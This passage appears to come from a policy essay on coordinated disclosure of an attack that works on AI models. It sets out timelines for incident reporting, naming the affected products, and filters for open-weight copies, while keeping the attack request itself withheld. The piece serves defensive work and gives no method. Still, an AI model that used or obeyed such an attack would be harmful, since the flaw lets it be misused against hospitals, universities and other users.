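Suppose the institute learns on day 20 that someone has used the attack. The case then changes from information sharing to incident reporting. The companies notify the authorities, and their own teams begin the response. The institute brings its public warning forward to day 27 at the latest. The warning names the affected products so that hospitals, universities and other customers can restrict their use, but it still leaves out the request.

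The case is hardest if Cedar publishes its model's weights. Cedar can repair its own service but not the copies people have already downloaded, so the attack will work on those for as long as anyone uses them, and giving Cedar more time wouldn't solve this. The institute should still publish the flaw and Cedar's name on day 90, and give companies that host the model a filter against the attack. It should keep the request itself private indefinitely, but let qualified researchers apply to see it so that people outside the institute and the three companies can check the finding.
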